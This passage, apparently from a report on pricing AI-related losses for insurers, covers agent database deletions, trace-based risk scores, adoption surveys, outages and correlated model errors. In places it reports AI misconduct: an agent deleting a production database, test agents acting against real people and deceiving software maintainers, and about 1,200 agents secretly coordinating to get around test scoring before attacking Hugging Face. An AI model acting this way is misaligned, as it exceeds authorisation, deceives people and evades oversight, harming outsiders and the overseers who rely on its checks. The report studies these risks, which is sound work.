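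The rest of the harm depended on the backups. The call also seemed to delete the database's backups, which no longer appeared in Railway's interface. But Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. If so, the lasting harm came mostly from the outage and the disruption around it. The OECD entry, dated three days after the deletion, lists significant data loss, so an analyst who relied on that entry alone would be scaling up a loss that Railway later reversed.

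Nobody has published a dollar figure for the incident, so the table uses an invented company. Its agent deletes the production database by mistake once in the first year. Each hour of outage costs $1,000, and rebuilding each day of lost records costs $2,000. The newest backup that the agent cannot delete is 90 days old, and recovery takes 30 hours. In every later row, the agent takes ten times as many actions with the same error rate per action.

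| Situation | Mistaken deletions per year | Cost of each | Annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Ten times the actions, nothing else changed | 10 | $210,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Ten times the actions, with a daily backup the agent cannot delete | 10 | $32,000 | $320,000 |
| Ten times the actions, with deletions that staff can undo within an hour | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
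| Ten times the actions, with a token that cannot reach production data | 0 | None | $0 |

A scale factor based on actions predicts the second row. In the fourth row, the annual loss is about a twentieth of the first year's, despite ten times the activity. Conversely, if the company also gave the agent access to its payment records, one mistake could cost far more with no increase in actions.

The fourth row is plausible. After the incident, Railway extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, so the same call could probably be undone there today. This complicates counting irreversible actions, because a change in the provider's policy can make an action reversible even if the agent does the same thing. Other providers may still delete data immediately. Rescaling the PocketOS incident to all of today's coding agents would therefore require knowing how many of them hold tokens that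 can delete live data, and how many of those deletions could be undone. Neither number appears to be public.

### Pricing a run from its log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to account for permissions and reversibility when pricing insurance. Its unit is the episode, which consists of one customer, one task and one trace (the log of tool calls and messages in a run). The paper calculates the claimable loss, which is the part of the expected loss that an insurer would have to pay.

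In the worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then migrates a live database. It takes ten actions: six reads, one edit, one test run, the migration and a final check.

The first step is to classify each action as, for example, a read, a write, a message, a payment or a deletion, based on the tool's name and the text of the command. The paper uses fixed rules for this rather than a language model, so that a customer or claims adjuster can check and contest the result. The rules make some mistakes, such as labelling a coding action as financial because the code contains a financial word.

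The second step is to score each action. Irreversibility, α, runs from 0 to 1. Reading scores 0, editing a file with a saved version history 0.10, deleting something that can be restored 0.70, emailing an outsider 0.80 and permanent deletion 1.00. Four other scores measure the action's reach (β), its uncertainty (γ), its timing (δ) and how clearly the log ties the outcome to the agent (ε). For coding tasks, the combined score is

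*r* = α × (0.35 σ(β) + 0.25 γ + 0.15 δ + 0.25 ε)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero however wide its reach. The migration has an α of 0.90 and the bracket comes to 0.69, so its score is 0.621. The edit scores 0.081, and the other eight actions score zero.

Next, the scores for the whole run become a probability of loss. The run's risk score, *R*, is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the score in the worst part of the run, which keeps one dangerous action from disappearing among many safe ones. Here the average is 0.070 and the worst score is 0.621, which gives an *R* of 0.290. The probability is then

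*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

or about 22%. Before the migration, it stood at 5.9%.

In the third step, Xu and colleagues give each type of customer an average value for the assets at stake, from $2,000 for one whose agents mostly look things up to $250,000 for one that uses them in financial operations. The expected loss from the same trace can therefore be 125 times as large for one customer as for another. In the migration example, the stake is $29,200 and the expected loss is 22.1% of that, or $6,453.

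Finally, the contract determines how much of this is claimable. The insurer subtracts the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer bears), applies a cap, and reduces the result if it isn't clear from the log that the agent was responsible. With a $5,000 deductible and a 10% reduction for doubtful responsibility, the claimable loss would be about $4,800. The premium is higher than the expected loss because it also includes a charge for very bad outcomes. In the example, the premium is $12,324, calculated without the deductible or the reduction.

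A count of tool calls is a poor guide to the cost of a run. In this example, the expected loss depends much more on whether the migration can be rolled back. If staff could roll it back, its α would fall to 0.20, the paper's value for a database insertion with rollback, and the expected loss would drop to about $2,000. If the agent instead read ten more files first, doubling its number of actions, the expected loss would fall only slightly, to about $5,900, because the extra reads add zeros to the average. Even that small fall is an oddity of the formula, since reading more files doesn't make a migration safer.

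The result also depends on seemingly technical choices, such as how to define the worst part of a run. The example uses the single worst action. Elsewhere, the paper uses the worst fifth of the actions, which would be the worst two in a ten-action run. Averaging those two lowers the probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. With a flat price for everyone using the same product, the average error was $17,700 per episode. Using the trace and the customer's details reduced the average error by 97%, to $569.

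Most of that improvement follows from how the simulation works. It draws a true probability of failure for each episode, then generates the action scores from that probability with some random noise. The correct price is the same probability multiplied by an assumed average loss. The traces therefore contain slightly noisy information about the correct price, and the small error confirms that the method can recover it. The test cannot show whether real logs are as informative, whether real losses have the assumed sizes, or how often deployed agents cause losses.

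Real logs seem to be much less informative. On 5,000 runs by real coding agents, the risk score reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler model based only on which tools each agent used scored slightly higher, at 0.658. Two experts reviewed 300 of the economic labels and left 295 unchanged, but according to the paper, this supports the logic of the labels and not the dollar amounts. The amounts are based on scenarios, which 31 public cases help to check. Those cases range from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot to a cyberattack that cost a payments company an estimated $2.3 billion, and most didn't involve an AI agent.

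The method also applies only to agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because without those limits there are no comparable past runs to learn from. OpenClaw, which can read email, manage calendars and run commands on its owner's computer, would be hard to price this way, but it is the kind of agent whose failures an analyst would most like to rescale.

### What insurers use today

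Most insurers that cover AI use less detailed methods. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, technology companies can buy ordinary cover for professional errors and add a clause about AI. The insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a company that sells payroll software. Trout and colleagues likewise describe company size and revenue as typical but crude stand-ins for exposure. A firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise internal documents can have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of customer-service agents.

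Revenue captures some of the severity of a failure, since a larger company usually loses more in each hour of an outage. Insurers can also verify revenue cheaply. But revenue doesn't show how many irreversible actions the company's agents take or whether they can delete its backups. A company whose premium depends only on revenue could give its agents full control of its databases, and the premium wouldn't change until it made a claim.

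Trout and colleagues propose that insurers measure AI use directly, by counting model calls and tokens. They also want records of which tools agents use and how often agents take high-impact actions, such as making payments or changing outside systems. Model providers already hold much of this information. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the case for it doesn't depend on that interest.

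Getting the data is harder. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that customers fear insurers will use internal records against them in a coverage dispute. Insurers also have a reason to avoid looking for weaknesses, since they could be liable if they found one and did nothing. The article's author had seen no public demonstration of a complete method for getting from a measurable property of an AI system to a price. Xu and colleagues attempt to provide one, but there are still no real claims to test it against.

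### Ten runs out of 122

Controlled tests provide a complete count of runs, which incident databases almost never do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

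Such actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. AISI reviewed every run, so it should have recorded nearly all of them. The rate is useful for comparing models in the same test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is too few to establish that their rate is zero.

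Multiplying 8.2% by the number of agents in use would be a mistake. For Moltbook, which had more than 2.8 million registered agents by early March, the result would be about 230,000 agents acting against real people. But the rate is per run, and an agent may make one run or thousands. A larger problem is that the runs were unlike ordinary use. AISI wanted to find out the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration the public cannot buy. The task was hard, and nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits.

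The ten runs weren't independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If all 122 runs had been independent, the usual statistical margin would put the underlying rate between about 4.5% and 14%. The real uncertainty is wider because some runs influenced others, and another 122 runs without that first agent might have produced far fewer cases.

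Even a reliable rate of unsanctioned actions would not measure how often agents cause harm, since every serious attempt in this test failed. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, so the share of attempts that succeed could be quite different elsewhere. To rescale this behaviour to deployed agents, an analyst would need to know how often it occurs when the filters are on, the tasks are ordinary and the agents have the permissions that customers actually grant. The analyst would also need the share of attempts that cause damage. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

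## How can dependence on AI in critical systems and the economy be counted?

The harm from a wrong output depends on how the output is used. Suppose an AI model reads an invoice for $1,000 as $10,000. If the model is summarising the invoice for a clerk who checks the original, the clerk loses a few seconds. If payment software acts on the model's reading, the company overpays by $9,000 and has to notice the error and recover the money. Zhu makes this point about insurance, arguing that a model that is a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool can be a much larger one inside payment systems, health care or industrial control. A count of users, messages or tokens would be the same in both cases.

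A company that builds a model into its work can suffer a second kind of loss when the model produces no output. The clerk can still read invoices without a summary, but the payment software may have to stop.

Four plausible measures of this dependence are the share of firms that use AI, the number of critical functions in which AI is part of the decision process, the value of the transactions that AI decides, and the output that stops when a model is unavailable. The share of firms is by far the easiest to find and probably the least informative.

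### The share of firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau collects the most frequent figures, sending a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the Bureau added questions about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By 4 October 2026, 24.6% were using it in some part of the business, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

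Dividing the second figure by the first gives a scale factor of 6.6, which is too high because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions". Adoption had reached about 10% on the old question by then, and it started at 17.3% on the new one. It therefore grew about 2.7-fold on the old question and 1.4-fold on the new one. Multiplying these gives a corrected factor of 3.8, assuming that both kinds of use grew at similar rates.

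The question changed again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The new wording asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), but nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The share answering yes hardly moved, so this change probably matters less than the first.

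Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. For rescaling, these levels matter less than the growth within one survey. But an analyst who combined the Census's 3.7% for 2023 with the executive survey's 69% for 2026 would get a scale factor of almost 19.

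Even a consistent series counts a bakery and a national bank as one firm each. Weighting firms by employment helps a little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the Census survey, found that the 18% of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. About a tenth of the businesses contacted responded, so the estimated levels could also be wrong if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

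These figures don't show what the firms use AI for. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses were using AI by early October 2026, slightly more than in the economy as a whole. Kent Applied adds that doctors' offices and other outpatient services were roughly twice as likely to use it as nursing homes and similar facilities. But the sector includes child care centres, and a clinic that drafts its appointment reminders with a chatbot counts the same as a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The 27.6% therefore doesn't measure how much medical care depends on AI.

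### Why a small share can produce a large loss

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, though not an AI failure, shows how misleading such counts can be. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, which models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses.

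Anyone who had judged the failure by the share of machines affected would have expected a nuisance. The loss was large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. When a laptop in a marketing department crashes, one person loses a day's work, but when the computers at an airport's check-in desks crash, hundreds of people miss their flights. Dividing the $5.4 billion by the 8.5 million devices gives about $635 per device, but this average is of little use for predicting the next failure. It would be far too high for home computers and far too low for check-in desks. (It also divides the losses of 500 companies by the devices of everyone affected.)

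CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed manual repair, and some companies took days to recover. Scaling the loss by those 78 minutes would have missed most of the disruption.

AI use appears to be similarly uneven. The payments company Ramp tracks spending by more than 85,000 American businesses, and Inc. Russia (2026) reports its figures for October 2026. That month, 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI. The median business spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the sample. A failure that affected only 1% of firms could therefore affect most paid use. However, Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and the figures leave out free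 tools and employees' personal subscriptions.

Heavy spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean critical use. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending whose purpose Ramp could identify, and an outage there mostly delays new code. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and an hour without the model is harder to make up there because customers are waiting.

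### Critical functions and the money that passes through them

A better count would cover only the functions where a failure does serious damage. British financial regulators come closest to collecting one. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their latest survey of AI in October 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises it in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm's business, but a count of adopters would give those ten firms very little weight.

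The survey also covers how much firms let AI decide. About 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The share of firms with agents is therefore a very poor measure of the share of decisions that agents make.

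These figures can't yet give us a scale factor. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings are mostly based on 105 full responses, and that the population and the scope of the questions changed after the 2024 survey. The rise in adoption from 75% to 86% may partly reflect those changes.

For the wider American economy, the Census survey counts the business functions that use AI but does not record which ones are critical. In the supplement that Bonney and colleagues analysed, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least likely to use AI. A failure in these functions would most directly stop goods from being made or delivered, so their lower use of AI suggests that physical output depends on AI less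 than the adoption rate implies.

A count of functions also misses how much work passes through each one. One bank might have a single AI system that screens every card payment, while another has ten that sort internal documents. It is also unclear when AI should count as making a decision. If a loan officer approves every AI recommendation within two seconds, the AI is in effect deciding. A workable rule might be to count a function only if the AI's output normally takes effect unless a person steps in.

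The value of the transactions that AI decides would solve the volume problem, at least in finance, but no regulator or statistical agency appears to publish it. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that the AI agent economy will handle trillions of dollars' worth of transactions by 2030. That projection cannot be used to rescale a loss to 2026, and British firms' reluctance to let agents make payments suggests that the present figure is much smaller, at least for agents in regulated finance.

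Even if the figure existed, it would overstate the money at risk. Suppose an AI system screens $1 billion of card payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. If the system approved everything for a day, the bank would lose up to $1 million, because the other $999 million is legitimate. This matters less for rescaling, because if the value screened doubles and the fraudulent share stays at 0.1%, the potential loss doubles too. The method fails if criminals notice the fault, since the fraudulent share would then rise. It also can't be used for most medical decisions. A decision to send a patient home has no transaction value, or only the price of the visit, and the harm from a wrong decision barely depends on that price.

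### What stops when the model is unavailable

An outage calls for a different calculation:

loss = output per hour that depends on the model × share without a fallback × hours

The last term is the easiest to find. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly degraded between 3:16 p.m. and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI traced the outage to new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. Some services recovered earlier, but 4.4 hours is a reasonable outage length to use as an example.

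The other two terms have to be assumed. Suppose a group of firms did $1 million worth of work per hour with a model in late 2023, and that this grew 3.8-fold by October 2026, in line with adoption in the Census survey. Suppose also that 5% of the work had no fallback in 2023, because most firms still had staff who could take over, and that this share had risen to 40% by 2026. The table compares the same outage in both years and shows the effect of changing only one of the two terms.

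| Situation | Output per hour that depends on the model | Share without a fallback | Loss over 4.4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $1.0 million | 5% | $220,000 |
| 2026, added use only | $3.8 million | 5% | $836,000 |
| 2026, lost fallbacks only | $1.0 million | 40% | $1,760,000 |
| 2026, both | $3.8 million | 40% | $6,688,000 |

In this example, the loss of fallbacks matters about twice as much as the growth in use. An analyst who scaled the 2023 loss by the growth in use alone would predict $836,000, about an eighth of the actual figure.

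This result depends on the invented percentages. If the share without a fallback had risen only to 15%, the added use would have mattered more, and at 19% the two effects would be equal. The share also can't exceed 100%, so if half the work already had no fallback in 2023, losing the remaining fallbacks could at most double the loss. Lost fallbacks therefore matter most where the early system was well protected, which is also where the early record looks most reassuring.

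A fallback can be a person, older software or a second model, and firms can lose one without deciding to. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 26% of survey respondents had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Roughly four firms skipped a hire for every one that laid someone off. For example, a shop that used to process 100 orders a day by hand might now process 300 with a model and the same staff. It hasn't dismissed anyone, but during an outage its staff can handle only a third of the orders.

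Dependence on AI would not show up in employment figures. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey supplement that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment from AI, and only 2.0% reported a decrease. This suggests that few firms have cut the staff who could take over from AI, but it doesn't show whether those staff could still do all the work.

The formula also simplifies how outages cause losses. Some customers will come back in the evening, so part of the output is delayed rather than lost. But Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) point out in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* that long dialogues and other multi-step generative AI tasks can irreversibly lose their progress when the service stops. Ten one-minute interruptions could therefore do more damage than a single ten-minute one. Losses also depend on timing. OpenAI's outage began after 6 p.m. in New York and after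 11 p.m. in London, and the same outage on a weekday morning in New York would have interrupted far more work.

Nobody seems to measure what share of work has no fallback. The British survey perhaps comes nearest. Firms described many of their cloud providers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. An exit plan is designed for a permanent move to another provider, which can take months, so a firm that has tested one may still be unable to cope with losing the service for an afternoon. A firm with no exit plan may also have staff who can manage without the service for four hours.

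### The case that adoption is shallow

All this may overstate how much the economy depends on AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) reports that a revision in October 2026 found that 78% of firms used AI but that it had added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth.

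Surveys also find that AI use is much more common than earnings gains from AI or its full integration into core operations. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) summarises McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but only 37% reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's programme for small American businesses, in which 86% used AI, while 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

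This evidence rules out using the adoption rate as a measure of dependence. Most firms could probably lose their AI tools for an afternoon without much harm. If so, much of the 3.8-fold growth in the Census figures comes from firms that added very little to the potential loss.

It is weaker evidence that the potential loss is small, because the executives were asked what they had gained by adopting AI, and a firm can come to depend on a system without gaining from it. If a company replaces its telephone staff with an AI system that costs the same, its earnings don't change, but an outage now leaves every caller without an answer. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked small firms more directly about losing AI. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports that 75% of those using it said that limiting their access would hurt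 their bottom line. The Chamber has an interest in that answer because it argues against restrictions on AI, and the firms may have been thinking of a permanent limit rather than a four-hour outage. The losses could also be concentrated in the minority of firms that have integrated AI deeply, as they were among CrowdStrike's customers.

Firms could measure their dependence on a model by switching it off for an hour at a quiet time and recording what stops. British financial firms may already have to do something similar. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model. If the FCA also collected the results in a standard form, including how much work stopped and how long it took to restart, analysts would no longer have to make up the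 5% and 40% figures.

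## Does ten times the use mean ten times the loss?

Every scale factor assumes that loss grows in proportion to use, so that ten times the use brings ten times the loss. The average loss may grow faster or slower than that. Even if it grows tenfold, the risk of a ruinous year can grow by much more or much less, depending on whether the added use causes more failures or makes each failure bigger.

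### More failures or bigger failures

Suppose an AI product causes one $1 million failure a year on average, and its use then grows tenfold. If the failures are independent, like lawyers' false citations, there will be about ten a year, each still costing $1 million. If they are shared, like Discord's mistaken bans, there will still be about one a year, but it will cost $10 million. The table assumes that failures occur at random times.

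| Situation | Failures per year | Cost of each | Average annual loss | Chance of a year with no loss | Chance of losing $30 million or more in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before growth | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 37% | Practically zero |
| Ten times the use, independent failures | 10 | $1 million | $10 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Ten times the use, shared failures | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 37% | 8% |

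An insurer that could pay just under $30 million a year would be ruined about once every 12 years if failures were shared, but practically never if they were independent. With shared failures, more than a third of years still have no losses, the same share as before use grew, so a year without losses is very little guide to how much a failure would now cost.

### What a heavy tail changes

Real losses vary in size, and a few very large ones may make up much of the total. A common model for such a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

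P(loss > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*a*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With *N* losses a year, the expected number above a high threshold *T* is *N*(*m* / *T*)^*a*.

Now let use grow by a factor of *k*. If growth multiplies the number of losses, *N* becomes *kN*, and the expected number above *T* also grows by a factor of *k*. If growth multiplies the size of every loss instead, a loss exceeds *T* whenever it would previously have exceeded *T* / *k*. The expected number above *T* is then

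*N*(*km* / *T*)^*a* = *k*^*a* × *N*(*m* / *T*)^*a*

so it grows by a factor of *k*^*a*. (This holds as long as *T* is at least *km*, because below that every loss exceeds the threshold.)

For a tenfold increase in size, the factor is about 5 if *a* is 0.7 and 100 if *a* is 2. The factor depends on how many losses were just below the threshold. If every loss becomes ten times larger, all those that were above $10 million are now above $100 million. If *a* is 2, there were 100 losses above $10 million for every one above $100 million, so the number above $100 million grows 100-fold. If *a* is 0.7, there were only about five. Failures ten times larger are therefore worse than ten times as many failures when *a* is above 1, and less bad when *a* is below 1.

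The average loss is finite only when *a* is above 1, and then equals *am* / (*a* − 1). If *a* is 0.7, the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. "Ten times the average loss" is then meaningless, but a typical year still has a meaningful total, and the largest loss makes up much of it. With *N* losses a year, the largest is roughly *mN*^(1/*a*), the size that one loss a year exceeds on average. Ten times as many losses therefore make the largest about 27 times larger, since 10^(1/0.7) is about 27. With a tail this heavy, the total loss in a typical year grows faster than use, even when failures are independent.

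Trout and colleagues warn insurers about the same problem. When a single loss can be far larger than all the others, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. Contract limits and companies' finite assets do cap actual losses, but a cap far above any recorded loss doesn't help much in estimating the average.

Both exponents are illustrations, and nobody seems to have enough data to choose between them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that AI catastrophes have been too few to estimate directly how strongly extreme losses cluster. It suggests estimating this from cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents, which would probably be the best source for *a* as well.

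### The risk that pooling leaves behind

Insurers normally deal with bad luck by pooling, which means covering so many customers that good and bad years cancel out. Xu and colleagues show why this does not work for shared failures. In their model, a shared failure occurs with probability *q* and affects every customer. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

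*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

where *S* is the average loss per customer in a shared failure and *I* is the average loss otherwise. With enough customers, individual luck cancels out, and the average is close to *I* in most years and close to *S* in a bad one. The expression above is the variance of a quantity that can take only those two values. The number of customers does not appear in it.

For example, suppose a shared failure happens in one year out of 100 and costs the average customer $50,000, while the average customer loses $1,000 in any other year. The expected loss is $1,490 per customer. As the insurer adds customers, the standard deviation of the average loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from the expected loss, approaches about $4,900 but falls no further. If customers' losses were instead independent of each other, with a standard deviation of $10,000 each, the standard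 deviation of the average loss would be $1,000 with 100 customers and $100 with 10,000.

An insurer with 10,000 such customers would collect about $15 million a year to cover expected losses and then owe $500 million in the bad year. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need payment limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for this kind of loss, however accurately they price each customer's policy.

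### Three providers

The real market is somewhat less concentrated than in that example, where everyone depends on one model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. If the customers in the example were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from $4,900 to about $2,800. All three would fail in the same year only once in a million years.

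It is reasonable to assume that some outages are independent, since the three companies run separate services, though they may rent computing power from the same cloud companies. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep backups with another provider, and that each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses.

A backup is less useful when the model keeps working but gives bad answers, because nobody knows to switch. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that if a change made a model invent answers to a certain kind of prompt, it would affect every company using the model at once, with no outside event to trigger the losses. Buying from several vendors doesn't help if they all build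 on the same model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) observes about insurers' own software.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Companies that use different models may still suffer the same failure if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one dataset, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second dataset, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

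Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

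The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 1.4. If serious failures were as strongly correlated as these errors, splitting customers among three providers would reduce the standard deviation in the insurance example only to about $4,100, instead of $2,800. Nobody has established that they are. A wrong judgement in a test is a much more ordinary event than a failure that costs every customer $50,000.

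Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation comes from his measure of error, the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

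Other evidence suggests that the overlap is smaller. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers in its test, while weaker models shared their error patterns. The test had 62 questions, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.36, still well below 0.56.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers was modestly above chance. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the excess averaged about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike by the paper's measure and 0.09 for the least alike. However, the paper's definition of chance already allows for wrong answers that models in general tend to give. That is sensible for identifying unusually similar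 pairs, but a measure of shared failures should also count the mistakes that every model tends to make.

Asking more models does not reliably correct errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

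Three leading models probably offer less protection than three independent ones would, at least against wrong answers. Losses from a shared error can build up gradually, unlike the sudden loss from an outage. If every model misreads the same Colombian statute, for example, lawyers will run into the mistake one at a time over months.

### When losses grow faster than use

If harm comes from interactions between agents, it can grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 100 agents can form 4,950, so ten times the agents means 110 times the possible pairs. But most pairs will never interact, and if each agent interacts with only as many others as before, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of agents.

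In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had originally aimed to get around the test's automated scoring. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days.

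The agents shared tools and split large problems into smaller tasks. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents whose records were sampled had received work that traced back to it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved alone.

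Proportional scaling makes little sense for such an event. It implies that 12 agents would have done a hundredth of the damage and 12,000 agents ten times as much. But 12 agents might well have done none, and 12,000 could have done far more than ten times as much, or less if they had run out of useful tasks to divide. One incident at one scale isn't enough to show how damage grows with the number of agents, especially since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

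Malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another could also keep losses from growing in proportion to use. Suppose each compromised agent passes the instructions to an average of 0.5 others. An outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches two on average before it dies out, because 1 / (1 − 0.5) is 2. If the agents' contacts grow by 80%, the average passed on rises to 0.9 and the outbreak reaches ten agents, five times as many. If that average exceeds 1, the outbreak can keep spreading until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. Trout and colleagues write that attacks of this kind have so far occurred only in researchers' demonstrations, without any major loss.

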